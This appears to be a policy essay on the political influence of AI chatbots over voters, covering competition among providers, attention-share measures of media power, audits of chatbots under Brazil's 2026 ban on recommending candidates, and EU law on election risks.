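Some philosophers would judge a developer's influence mainly by its results. Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to an equal share of political power, and that we should choose whichever system best protects people's other rights. Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant has a right not to be judged by a jury that ignores the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under decisions made incompetently.

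Critics of Brennan usually object to his willingness to give uninformed people fewer votes, or none. An assistant could make voters more competent while leaving everyone with one vote. If it helped a town avoid a corrupt mayor, an objection about who set the assistant's default might seem too fussy to the people he would have harmed.

However, making each voter better informed doesn't always make the group's decision better. The best-known argument that majorities decide well, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of picking the better candidate. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each voter does much better, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. Even if just 20 of them follow it and the rest judge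 independently, the majority is right only about 93% of the time.

Real voters share many of their mistakes, so without the assistant the majority would be right less than 98% of the time, and a very good adviser might still improve the result. Many elections also have no answer that is better for everyone. But the example shows why good advice to individuals won't necessarily make the election go better. Lazar and Manuali raise a related concern that AI agents voting in citizens' place might lack the citizens' variety of thinking.

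Someone who cares only about results also has to compare the assistant with feasible alternatives. An assistant that gave the same advice but had published settings and outside checks would be harder to misuse after a change of owner. Arneson's view therefore does not support secrecy unless openness would make the advice worse.

A different defence is that an informed vote better expresses what a citizen wants than an uninformed one does. If a voter who wants lower rents chooses Brown because she has confused his housing plan with Adams's, her vote works against her aim. Such mistakes seem to affect national results. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used survey data to estimate how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had all been fully informed. Incumbents did nearly five percentage points better in the actual results than in his estimates.

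Revel and Pénigaud are wary of treating an estimate like this as the people's will. Even a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under better conditions rather than what it thinks now. They regard the collective will as indeterminate, so several representations of it may be reasonable. They suggest using such results as a guide and warn against making them binding.

An assistant that clears up the confusion about the housing plans helps the voter get what she wants, and the developer needn't favour either candidate to do that. But the ten voters torn between buses and taxes could know everything about Adams and Brown and still be torn, so the developer can't claim that choosing for them by default expresses their will. The assistant could tell them that the candidates are tied, based on what they have told it so far, and let them break the tie.

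## Does competition among AI providers limit their political influence?

If ChatGPT's answers favour one party, OpenAI's rivals have a reason to tell people. Users can move to an assistant they trust more, and an assistant that favours the other party may cancel out the effect on the vote. Competition works like this only if rivals can detect the slant, users notice it and care enough to leave, and assistants with opposite slants have similar numbers of followers.

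Economists have long asked whether competition reduces bias in newspapers and broadcasting. Their answer depends on whether the bias comes from the owners or the audience.

### Bias that owners want

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) argue in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that competition works well against bias that owners or governments want but readers don't. One of their examples is the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, over bribes to mainly Republican congressmen. Republican newspapers at first called the story a lie, and their readers learned few of the facts. Democratic papers kept reporting it, and the Republican papers eventually printed as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones did. Republican editors presumably knew that some readers would learn the facts elsewhere and stop trusting them.

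Competition can also make it harder for a government to silence the press. In a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, which Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify, N outlets hold the same damaging story, and any one of them could earn R by being the only one to print it. The government must therefore pay each outlet at least R to stay silent, and it will do so only if silence is worth at least N × R to it. If silence is worth $40 million and the story would earn $10 million, the government would pay to silence three outlets but not five.

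The result can change if the government threatens outlets instead of paying them. A severe enough threat can deter any number of firms, and the government spends nothing if they all obey. The American rules on "woke AI" are closer to a threat than a bribe, since any developer could lose federal contracts over them. Having more developers might not help much against such rules.

Slant is also harder to expose in an assistant than in a newspaper, because an assistant's conversations are private. Rivals can still test for it, as Anthropic did when it published even-handedness scores for models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta. But users and reporters caught Grok's worst failures, and no developer seems to publish tests of how its rivals' models describe the candidates in particular races.

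A media company also has more to lose from a biased story than an AI provider has from a biased answer. After a *New York Times* reporter was found to have invented material, two top editors resigned. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote an executive who said afterward that a media company has "nothing else to sell" but its credibility. OpenAI, by contrast, also sells help with computer code, homework and letters. Only a tiny share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude are about elections. Someone who noticed a slanted answer about a county judge might reasonably keep using an assistant that was good at everything else.

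### Bias that users want

Competition can worsen bias when customers like it. In a 2005 model by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, readers enjoy news that confirms what they already believe. Competing newspapers then divide the market, with one slanting left and another right, and each reader hears mostly from her own side. Someone who read every paper could work out the truth, but few people want to. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare this to a trial in which half the jury hears only the prosecution and the other half only the defence.

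There is some historical evidence that competition limits political influence. An abstract that Sokol posted describes a study by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson of American newspapers in the early twentieth century. The study found that households preferred like-minded papers, and that papers tried both to suit local tastes and to differ from their competitors.

People may also choose like-minded news because they think it is more accurate, and competition is then more useful. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro model readers who rate a source more highly when it agrees with what they expected. Outlets slant their reports to look well informed, but they risk embarrassment if a rival proves them wrong. The model predicts less bias when readers later get independent evidence of what was true. By that reasoning, competition should do more to correct errors about registration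 deadlines than to correct voting advice, because a voter soon discovers that a deadline was wrong but never finds out how the losing candidate for judge would have done.

Even without a rival, an AI company can divide its users in this way by giving each of them a different answer. The shift towards the user's party in the Princeton audit was slight, but competition gives developers a reason to increase it if users like it. Brookings, citing Stanford researchers, notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. However, participants in Stray and colleagues' study rated answers that argued for their own side only slightly above balanced ones, so developers may gain little commercially from political flattery.

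Customers may also not want political information very much. One vote rarely decides an election, so a voter gains little from studying the candidates, although everyone else benefits if she does. Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss this as a reason a competitive market might supply too little serious news. A developer likewise has little to gain from researching two candidates for county judge, since hardly anyone chooses an assistant for that.

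### Measuring power by attention

A common measure of competition is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. In 2015, American officials considered a market unconcentrated if it scored below 1,500, and *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) reported scores of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. Yet Prat found that News Corp, which owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, could in theory have changed the result of almost any presidential election. Most voters followed only a few of the many outlets available.

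Prat therefore measures power by attention share. An outlet scores 1 for a voter who follows only that outlet, ¼ for a voter who follows it and three others, and 0 for a voter who doesn't follow it. Its attention share, a, is its average score over all voters.

In the simplest version of his model, each voter remembers a single news item, chosen at random from the outlets she follows. Suppose a share s of honest news items favour Brown, the better candidate. If every outlet is honest, Brown gets a share s of the vote and leads by 2s − 1. Now suppose one owner reports only items that favour Adams. Brown's vote falls to (1 − a)s, and Adams wins if this is less than ½, which happens when s is less than 1 / (2(1 − a)). Putting that value into 2s − 1 gives the largest lead the owner can overturn:

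power = a / (1 − a)

This formula is the same as the one for a bloc of voters who all follow one assistant, except that attention share replaces the share of voters who follow it. News Corp's power came to 22 points, which implies an attention share of about 18%.

Prat presents this as an upper limit. He assumes that the owner cares only about winning, and that voters neither leave a biased outlet nor see through its bias. If a share b of voters are immune to the bias, (1 − b)a replaces a in the formula. In his calibration, based on studies of how much news outlets changed votes, 91% of voters are immune.

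In the October survey by Pew Research Center, 8% of American adults said they used chatbots for election information. The table shows what ChatGPT's power would be if all of them had used it.

| How the 8% used ChatGPT | Attention share | Largest lead it could overturn | If 91% of voters are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| As their only source | 8% | 8.7 points | 0.7 points |
| As one of four equal sources | 2% | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |

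The figure in the second row is more realistic, since most of these people were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere. It is still too high, because some of them used other chatbots. ChatGPT therefore probably had far less power over the national vote than the biggest broadcasters. According to Columbia Business School, Prat and Kennedy found that each of 36 countries had at least one media organisation with an attention share of 8% or more.

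But attention shares can differ greatly between races. If 20% of the people voting for a county judge read nothing about the candidates except ChatGPT's answer, ChatGPT's attention share in that race is 20%, and it could overturn a lead of 25 points. The other voters might have learned about the candidates from many different sources, each with far less influence.

### When opposite slants cancel

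Prat's formula leaves out owners who push in the opposite direction, though he says they would reduce the damage. Suppose a share d of voters do whatever an assistant tells them. A share q of these followers use an assistant that always recommends Adams, and the rest use one that always recommends Brown. Adams gets dq of the electorate's votes from them and Brown gets d(1 − q), so the net push towards Adams is

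dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

If d is 10% and q is 60%, the push is 2 points. It would be 10 points with only the first assistant, and zero if the two were equally popular.

The table works this out for 10,000 voters. The 1,000 followers would split evenly between Adams and Brown if they had no assistant.

| Situation | Followers voting for Adams | Followers voting for Brown | Followers who changed their vote | Effect on the margin |
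|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| One assistant, for Adams | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 10 points |
| Two assistants, 60% use the one for Adams | 600 | 400 | 500 | 2 points |
| Two assistants, each voter uses the one that shares her view | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Competition cuts the effect on the margin from 10 points to 2, but just as many people vote differently because of an assistant. In the third row, 300 Brown supporters switch to Adams and 200 Adams supporters switch to Brown. Each of them depends on the assistant as much as before, though the vote count would barely reflect that dependence.

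The developers also keep most of their power. If the developer whose assistant favours Adams changed its default to favour Brown, all 1,000 followers would vote for Brown, and the margin would move by 12 points. If that developer instead bought the rival assistant and made it favour Adams too, the push towards Adams would go from 2 points back to 10. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes that regulators review media mergers by attention share, which would at least show them how many voters the merged company would reach.

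In the last row, the followers use assistants that match their party, so no vote changes. The formula can be misleading in this case. If 600 of the followers had already preferred Adams and used the assistant that agreed with them, d(2q − 1) would still be 2 points, but Adams would have had that lead without any assistant.

Sorting has drawbacks. Followers hear nothing that might change their minds, and they may still copy the assistant's choices in primaries and nonpartisan races, where party loyalty doesn't determine their vote.

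### Who uses which assistant

The American market is very unevenly divided among providers. The table's first column comes from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and the second from an Ipsos survey of 2,021 adults (2026). The third comes from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates of website visits from the analytics firm Similarweb.

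| Assistant | Adults who ever use it, February 2026 | Adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | Share of US web visits, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% | 62.9% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% | 16.5% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% | Not counted |
| Grok | 8% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% | 14.8% |

The web shares cover seven assistants and leave out most use inside apps and other products. They give a Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, of about 4,460, eight times the figure for radio. Claude's share of visits is much larger than its share of people, partly because it grew quickly after the two surveys and perhaps because its users visit more often. Measured by active users worldwide, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026).

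On these figures, opposite slants would probably cancel only a little. In Convovo's forced-choice test, OpenAI's model nearly always named the Democrat and Grok nearly always the Republican. If followers were split in proportion to Pew's figures of 44% and 8%, q would be 85%. With d at 10%, Democrats would gain about 7 of the 10 points they would get if ChatGPT had no rival. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because both apps at first refuse to choose and ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean much less.

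Users don't seem to sort themselves much by party either. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research firm, found that 29% of Republicans used ChatGPT for research, compared with 26% of Democrats and 24% of independents. Democrats use AI somewhat more at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of them used it at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. So a slant in ChatGPT's answers would reach many people who would not have chosen that slant.

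Many people also use an assistant they didn't choose. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists where companies have put their own assistants: Gemini in Google Search, Gmail and Android, Copilot in Windows, Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram, and Grok in X. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that Google's AI summaries, which appear in ordinary searches, have kept growing, while use of AI Mode, which people have to select, has levelled off and begun to fall. A voter who reads a summary because she uses Google has not compared it with alternatives, so competition on the quality of political answers is unlikely to affect what she sees.

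### Do users leave?

ChatGPT has lost much of its market share, so no developer's position is secure. Its share of worldwide visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then rose to 56.6% in October, according to Momentic. Its share of app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

However, few people seem to have left ChatGPT. It had between 5.35 and 6.17 billion web visits each month from July 2025 to October 2026, with no clear decline. Its share fell because people used Gemini and Claude more.

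The nearest thing to a political boycott followed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by 295% and that 1.5 million people pledged to quit. The source is weak, but the timing fits Momentic's finding that Claude's visits more than doubled, from 290 million in February to 614 million in March. Even if everyone had kept their pledge, ChatGPT would have lost only about 0.1% of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September. They were also protesting a deal they had read about in the news, which is much easier to notice than a slant in an answer.

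Grok had the most visible political failures of any assistant, and there is little sign that these drove users away. It praised Hitler in July 2025. Its share of worldwide web visits was 2.6% in May of that year, 2.4% in October and 3.5% the following January. That share had fallen to 1.9% by October 2026, but nothing connects the drop to politics. The figures also miss people who use Grok on X, where the failures happened. Publicity doesn't seem to have won Grok many users either. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* found that awareness of Grok had risen 7.5 points, to about 38%, while active use had risen only 1.5 points.

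Subtler slants are even less likely to make people leave a provider. When researchers asked Americans to judge models' answers for slant, many saw a lean to the left, but someone asking about her own ballot isn't looking for bias and usually sees only one answer. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues cite, people mistook agreement for lack of bias. Users who do the same might even abandon an assistant that challenged them and keep one that flattered them.

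Comparing assistants might make slant easier to notice, and many people could do it. In Pew's February survey, about half of adults use a chatbot, and the shares who use each one add up to 116% of adults, so the average user has tried more than two. Nobody seems to have measured how many users ask more than one chatbot the same election question.

### How different are the rivals?

A second opinion is worth much less if it comes from the same source. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that extra newspapers add little if they all reprint the same wire stories. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of facts about candidates wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about 1% of the time. If half of each assistant's errors come from a source they share, they are both wrong about 5% of the time. A voter who assumes the errors are independent and trusts any answer the assistants agree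 on would then face about five times the risk of error she expected.

Competing models sometimes make the same choice for no good reason. For example, models from four companies all recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning Japanese voters, which may be partly because they share sources. Free Systems reports that Japanese publishers called on AI companies in 2025 to respect the blocks on their websites, and that two newspapers, *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei*, sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each. If every developer loses access to the same newspapers and keeps access to the same party websites, more competitors won't correct the imbalance. A developer could offer better answers by paying for a licence, but this would be worthwhile only if enough users cared about Japanese politics.

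Developers train their models on much of the same text. Brookings attributes the liberal lean of mainstream chatbots partly to text from Wikipedia and from Reddit, whose users lean left. Holistic News' *Do Chatbots Threaten Democracy?* suggests that the people who rate answers during post-training may share political instincts. Both are plausible reasons why rival models resemble each other, but neither source isolates their effects.

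The split between OpenAI's model and Grok in October shows that rivals can also differ sharply. But the difference may depend on web search, because IBTimes UK reports that Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared without it. xAI could therefore remove that preference quickly by changing how Grok searches, and voters who counted on it to balance ChatGPT would have no say in the change.

#### Openly partisan chatbots

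A company could declare its chatbot's politics, as newspapers have often declared theirs, and users could then allow for the bias. Such chatbots have done poorly so far. Gab's Arya rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, according to Brookings, but it often contradicted itself and garbled words. Truth Social's Truth Search still leaned left, and when asked about public broadcasting, it cited only one article on the subject, along with others on education and the Chinese Communist Party. Neither chatbot appears in Momentic's list of assistants with their own websites and at least about 50 million monthly visits.

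Holistic News gives two reasons why such chatbots stay small. A good model needs a lot of money, computing power and expertise, and an openly right-wing one attracts accusations of extremism that put off customers. xAI had the money to overcome the first problem, but its chatbot, Grok, is still a minor assistant. David Rozado, who has studied political bias in many models, warns that partisan chatbots could reinforce what their users already believe. This would resemble the divided market in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, although users would at least know which side they were on.

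#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which makes it much cheaper to enter the market. No developer could change a downloaded copy overnight. A newspaper or an election commission could build its own assistant on one of these models, with its own sources and instructions, and could also retrain the model. Holistic News describes a 2024 study from Brown University, PoliTune, in which researchers used selected examples to move a single model towards very different political positions.

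This gives voters more choice in principle, but it doesn't bring the new assistant users. DeepSeek's own assistant had 3.5% of worldwide visits in October and 1% of American ones. These figures don't count products that other companies have built on its models, so they understate DeepSeek's reach. A new assistant also inherits whatever its builder leaves unchanged, much as Truth Search still leaned left while running on Perplexity.

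### What competition can check

Competition works best against a slant that anyone can reproduce, that favours one side, and that many users dislike. If ChatGPT praised every Democrat and criticised every Republican, a rival could publish the answers the same day, and Republican users would have good reason to leave. OpenAI would also lose money from customers in both parties who wanted accurate answers. The threat of losing customers probably restrains developers more than the amount of switching suggests, because a company that avoids an obvious slant gives users no such reason to leave.

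Rivals have much less opportunity to win users away from an assistant that flatters them. If it tells conservatives and liberals what each hope to hear, neither group has anything to complain about, and a rival that told both they were wrong might lose them. The effects on the parties' vote totals may cancel out, but users on both sides end up worse informed.

Competition does little to correct omissions that all the assistants share. If none of them has found a challenger's plan for the county court, a voter can consult four assistants and become more confident in an incomplete answer. A newspaper or civic group with its own records could supply the missing information, but it would have to pay for work that hardly any user would notice.

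Developers share a reason to make their assistants refuse to tell people how to vote, because they all fear the same backlash. Andrew Hall points out in Free Systems that none of them has an interest in advertising its product as a political adviser. A voter who gets too little help from one assistant may therefore get no more from another. But if some voters want a candidate's name, competition could make developers less cautious. If Anthropic kept Claude more cautious than OpenAI's assistant, which named candidates much more readily in the Yale study, it could lose some of those voters to OpenAI. Competition would then weaken a limit that developers had placed on their own influence.

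## How do election and AI laws in Brazil and the European Union treat voting advice?

Competition may push developers to name candidates more readily, but a law that binds every company can remove that pressure. Brazil tried this in March 2026 by forbidding AI assistants to recommend candidates, even to voters who ask. The European Union allows voting advice but requires some companies to look for and reduce the risks that their AI poses to elections.

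### What Brazil bans

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, known as the TSE, both organises elections and judges disputes about them. Its judges approved the ban unanimously on 2 March, seven months before the presidential election. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), a company that offers an AI system may not let it do either of these things, "even if requested by the user":

1. rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances
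2. give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, directly or indirectly

Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the text, said its purpose was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

The ban applies to "application providers", so OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT, and a newspaper that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model would presumably be responsible for that chatbot. Michelotti and Dourado (2026) point out in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* that the court never defined "chatbot" or "generative AI". The court's definition of artificial intelligence is very broad and includes logic-based systems that produce recommendations, so a questionnaire site like Germany's Wahl-O-Mat might also break the rule, even though anyone can check its formula.

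The word "disfavour" could make a company liable for uneven refusals. During São Paulo's mayoral race in 2024, Gemini wouldn't say who Guilherme Boulos or Tabata Amaral was but answered the same question about four of their rivals, according to Brasil 247's *TSE proíbe chatbots de favorecer candidatos nas eleições*.

### An unclear penalty

The paragraph that contains the ban sets no penalty, but another article of the resolution provides for daily fines. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could still order a daily fine for voting advice, though nobody has set the amounts in advance and companies could challenge them (The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026).

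A company might also challenge the ban itself. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the lawyer Fernando Neisser says that the court can fill in the details of election law but that a resolution "cannot create a new penalty, a new crime or a new unlawful act". Congress gave the court wider authority over digital technology in 2009, so such a case would be hard to predict.

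Veja's *MPF e TSE apertam o cerco contra desinformação por inteligência artificial* reports that Brazil's electoral court can fine anyone who ignores an order to remove disinformation 100,000 to 150,000 reais per hour. Such orders work much better for public posts than for private voting advice, because the voter has already read the advice by the time a judge learns of it.

The resolution also requires companies to write compliance plans with deadlines and measurable indicators. A company needs a plan to qualify for certain registrations with the court, but these registrations seem to concern paid political promotion. A developer that sells no political advertising may lose little by not writing a plan.

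### What assistants did under the ban

Several weeks after the ban, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates for 2026 would be, and all three gave rankings. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, although Tarcísio had already ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, came last or didn't appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said that Gemini's answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views.

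For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio tested seven assistants more systematically, in March before the ban and again in May. Researchers opened a new free account with each assistant and asked questions such as "Who is the best candidate for president?" in separate chats. The table shows the share of answers that ranked candidates.

| Assistant | March, before the ban | May, under the ban |
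|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The table shows that two months after the ban, most developers hadn't made their assistants stop ranking candidates. The rise in the average doesn't show that the ban backfired. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per assistant, so a single answer would move a score by 9 points. Meta also replaced its model in April, which probably explains why Meta AI stopped refusing.

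ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates, even by their standing in the polls, so these figures aren't rates of recommendation. In one example, Claude declined to say who was best and then summarised the polls, starting with Lula. Grok went much further when asked who would be best at fighting crime, giving a "practical recommendation" to see Ronaldo Caiado as having the best record. Perplexity called Tarcísio the "strongest name" for governor of São Paulo and cited betting-market odds, although the question was who would be best.

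Assistants matched voters with candidates even more readily when the voters described themselves. Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Ekō posed as three voters with different politics and asked four chatbots 25 questions. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) reports that Grok recommended Flávio Bolsonaro to the conservative voter and Lula to the progressive one. Grok also told the conservative that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with that profile.

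In the largest study, three Brazilian research groups analysed 1,679 chatbot conversations in late August. Veja's *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* reports that the chatbots often refused to name a candidate but still sorted candidates by the user's priorities, either stated by the user or inferred by the chatbot. The rate of this matching ranged from 49.6% for ChatGPT to 98% for DeepSeek. Claude indicated candidates in 4% of cases, ChatGPT in 10.4% and DeepSeek in 88.2%.

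DeepSeek had been the most cautious assistant in May. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the May questions included no information about the voter. American audits of ChatGPT found a similar gap between its answers to single questions and its answers in conversations where users shared their views.

### Who enforced the ban

The same gap may explain why Brazilian authorities disagreed about compliance. On 2 September, the court's unit on disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The tools could have behaved this way when asked directly but not in longer conversations.

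The prosecutors had doubts and had already been meeting the companies behind the seven assistants. Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reports that they were investigating technology firms and had asked the court about its own meetings with AI platforms. No fine or court order over voting advice seems to have become public before the first round on 4 October.

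Enforcement is difficult. Neisser told Courthouse News that the court had worked with social networks since 2018 but had no similar arrangement with OpenAI, and probably wouldn't have one ready for this election. Karina Santos, who helped lead the institute's tests, says in *Estudo mostra que 85% dos chatbots de IA ranqueiam ou priorizam pré-candidatos* (2026) that assistants' behaviour changes with the context, the day, updates and the user. Her institute, ITS Rio, now collects answers about the presidential race and all 27 races for governor every day, and outside researchers can apply to use them. The court could use this archive to see when a developer changes its assistant's answers, though the institute collects the answers through the API, not the consumer apps.

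### The AI Act's election clause

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which its Annex III lists by use. Point 8(b) covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans where a party's volunteers deliver leaflets.

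Whether ChatGPT counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant and says it trains the system not to favour candidates. On a literal reading, point 8(b) therefore does not cover ChatGPT, even though it often suggests a candidate once users have shared their views. A start-up selling an app called "Find My Candidate" would find it harder to avoid being covered, but it could still argue that it intends to inform voters rather than influence them.

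There is a case for reading the Act more broadly. Its preamble recognises that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems, and a developer that adds election features should expect voters to ask for advice. Expecting that use is different from intending to influence votes, though the literal reading gives companies an incentive to disclaim voting advice without doing much to prevent it. The European Commission was supposed to clarify such cases with guidelines and practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it missed that deadline.

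If an assistant did fall under point 8(b), its developer would have to:

- identify the risks to users' rights and reduce them
- examine the data for biases that could affect those rights
- test the system's accuracy and document how it works
- keep logs and make human oversight possible
- register the system in an EU database

The developer would check its own compliance, because the Act requires no outside assessor for election systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

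None of these rules would forbid the assistant from naming a candidate. But Google itself would have had to look for faults like Gemini's tendency to recommend the AfD too often, which outside researchers found. The Act doesn't specify how much slant is too much, so the developer would also be the first to judge that.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will therefore not yet apply during France's presidential election in April 2027.

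### Duties on the most powerful models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whether or not the developer meant to influence voters. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce risks that could spread across the EU, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

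The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists harm to democratic processes as a risk. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance also lists "harmful manipulation", which it describes as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

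This could reach a developer whose model is very good at political persuasion, but it fits an assistant's defaults much less well. If an assistant always breaks ties in favour of the larger party because that party publishes more web pages, many votes could depend on this default even though nobody has strategically distorted anything. The duties also apply to the model, while a slant in voting advice may come from the search tools or instructions that the company adds later.

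### Search engines, social networks and advertisements

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing this problem because it requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, whether or not anyone intended those risks. The companies must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

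These duties apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. Designated services include Google Search, Bing, Facebook, Instagram and X, so the law can apply to AI features inside them. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use on X, over sexualised images rather than voting advice.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Designation would cover ChatGPT as a search engine, so it might not cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Smaller assistants would have no such duties.

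In its 2024 election guidelines, the European Commission asks designated services to use reliable sources for AI answers about voting, warn users about errors and point them to official information. This works well for questions about registration deadlines but helps much less with choosing between two parties, because there is no official source for which one fits a voter better.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers messages on behalf of parties and candidates, as well as other messages designed to influence votes. These messages are normally paid for, but a company's in-house work can also count. Advertisements must carry a label showing who paid, and advertisers may use personal data to target people only under strict conditions, including explicit consent. The rules would cover a place in ChatGPT's answers that a party had paid for,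 but usually not an ordinary answer that nobody paid for, even if that answer influenced more votes.

### One best match under each law

Suppose a voter asks an assistant which party fits her best, and it names one after asking her ten questions about taxes, schools and crime. The table is based on this case.

| Law | Does it reach the match? | What must the company do? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
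| Brazil's resolution | Yes | Stop naming or ranking parties | Slant in private answers that nobody reports |
| AI Act, point 8(b) | From December 2027, if the company intends to influence votes | Test for bias, document the system and keep logs | General assistants with another stated purpose |
| AI Act, systemic risk | If the assistant runs on one of the most powerful models | Assess and reduce large-scale manipulation | Defaults that nobody chose strategically |
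| Digital Services Act | If the service is designated | Assess election risks and pay for audits | Smaller assistants, and perhaps answers without a search |
| Political advertising regulation | Mainly if someone paid for the match | Label it and limit targeting | Unpaid answers |

In São Paulo, an AI assistant could legally explain what each party says about taxes, but it couldn't tell a voter which party agreed with her on eight of ten questions. In Cologne, it could name the party, and EU law might never require anyone to check whether it names some parties too often.

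The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover a fixed-formula site like the ordinary Wahl-O-Mat, though Brazil's rule might ban a similar site.

The EU's approach is better for finding slant, because an auditor or researcher can compare thousands of answers and find a pattern that no single voter would notice. When nobody can agree on what a fair answer would be, Brazil's approach is better at limiting a developer's influence, because the AI does not recommend a party and the developer's defaults therefore cannot determine which one it recommends.

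### What a ban costs

A ban on ranking candidates takes the most help away from voters who know little about them. Brazilians in 2026 also had to choose members of Congress and of their state legislature, and in a large state hundreds of people run for these seats. An assistant can lawfully explain what any one candidate stands for, but a voter who doesn't know whom to ask about needs to narrow the list first. An assistant that narrowed it according to her priorities would be ranking candidates, which the ban prohibits.

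The better the advice would have been, the more help she loses. The Dutch data protection authority's test showed that assistants often match voters badly, so for now a ban also protects some voters from poor advice. That argument will weaken if matching improves, and Brazil's rule has no exception for accurate assistants.

It is also hard to draw the line between comparing candidates and favouring one. ITS Rio found the four verbs "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" unclear and, without settled case law, had to choose its own interpretation. An assistant that lists two candidates must put one of them first. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports a study by FGV, a Brazilian university, which found that AI systems named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of answers that mentioned both. The article adds that this is not a sign of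 political preference, and following the polls or starting with the sitting president could produce the same order. Alphabetical order would put Bolsonaro first. The court could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of lawful answers and accepting lists in random order.

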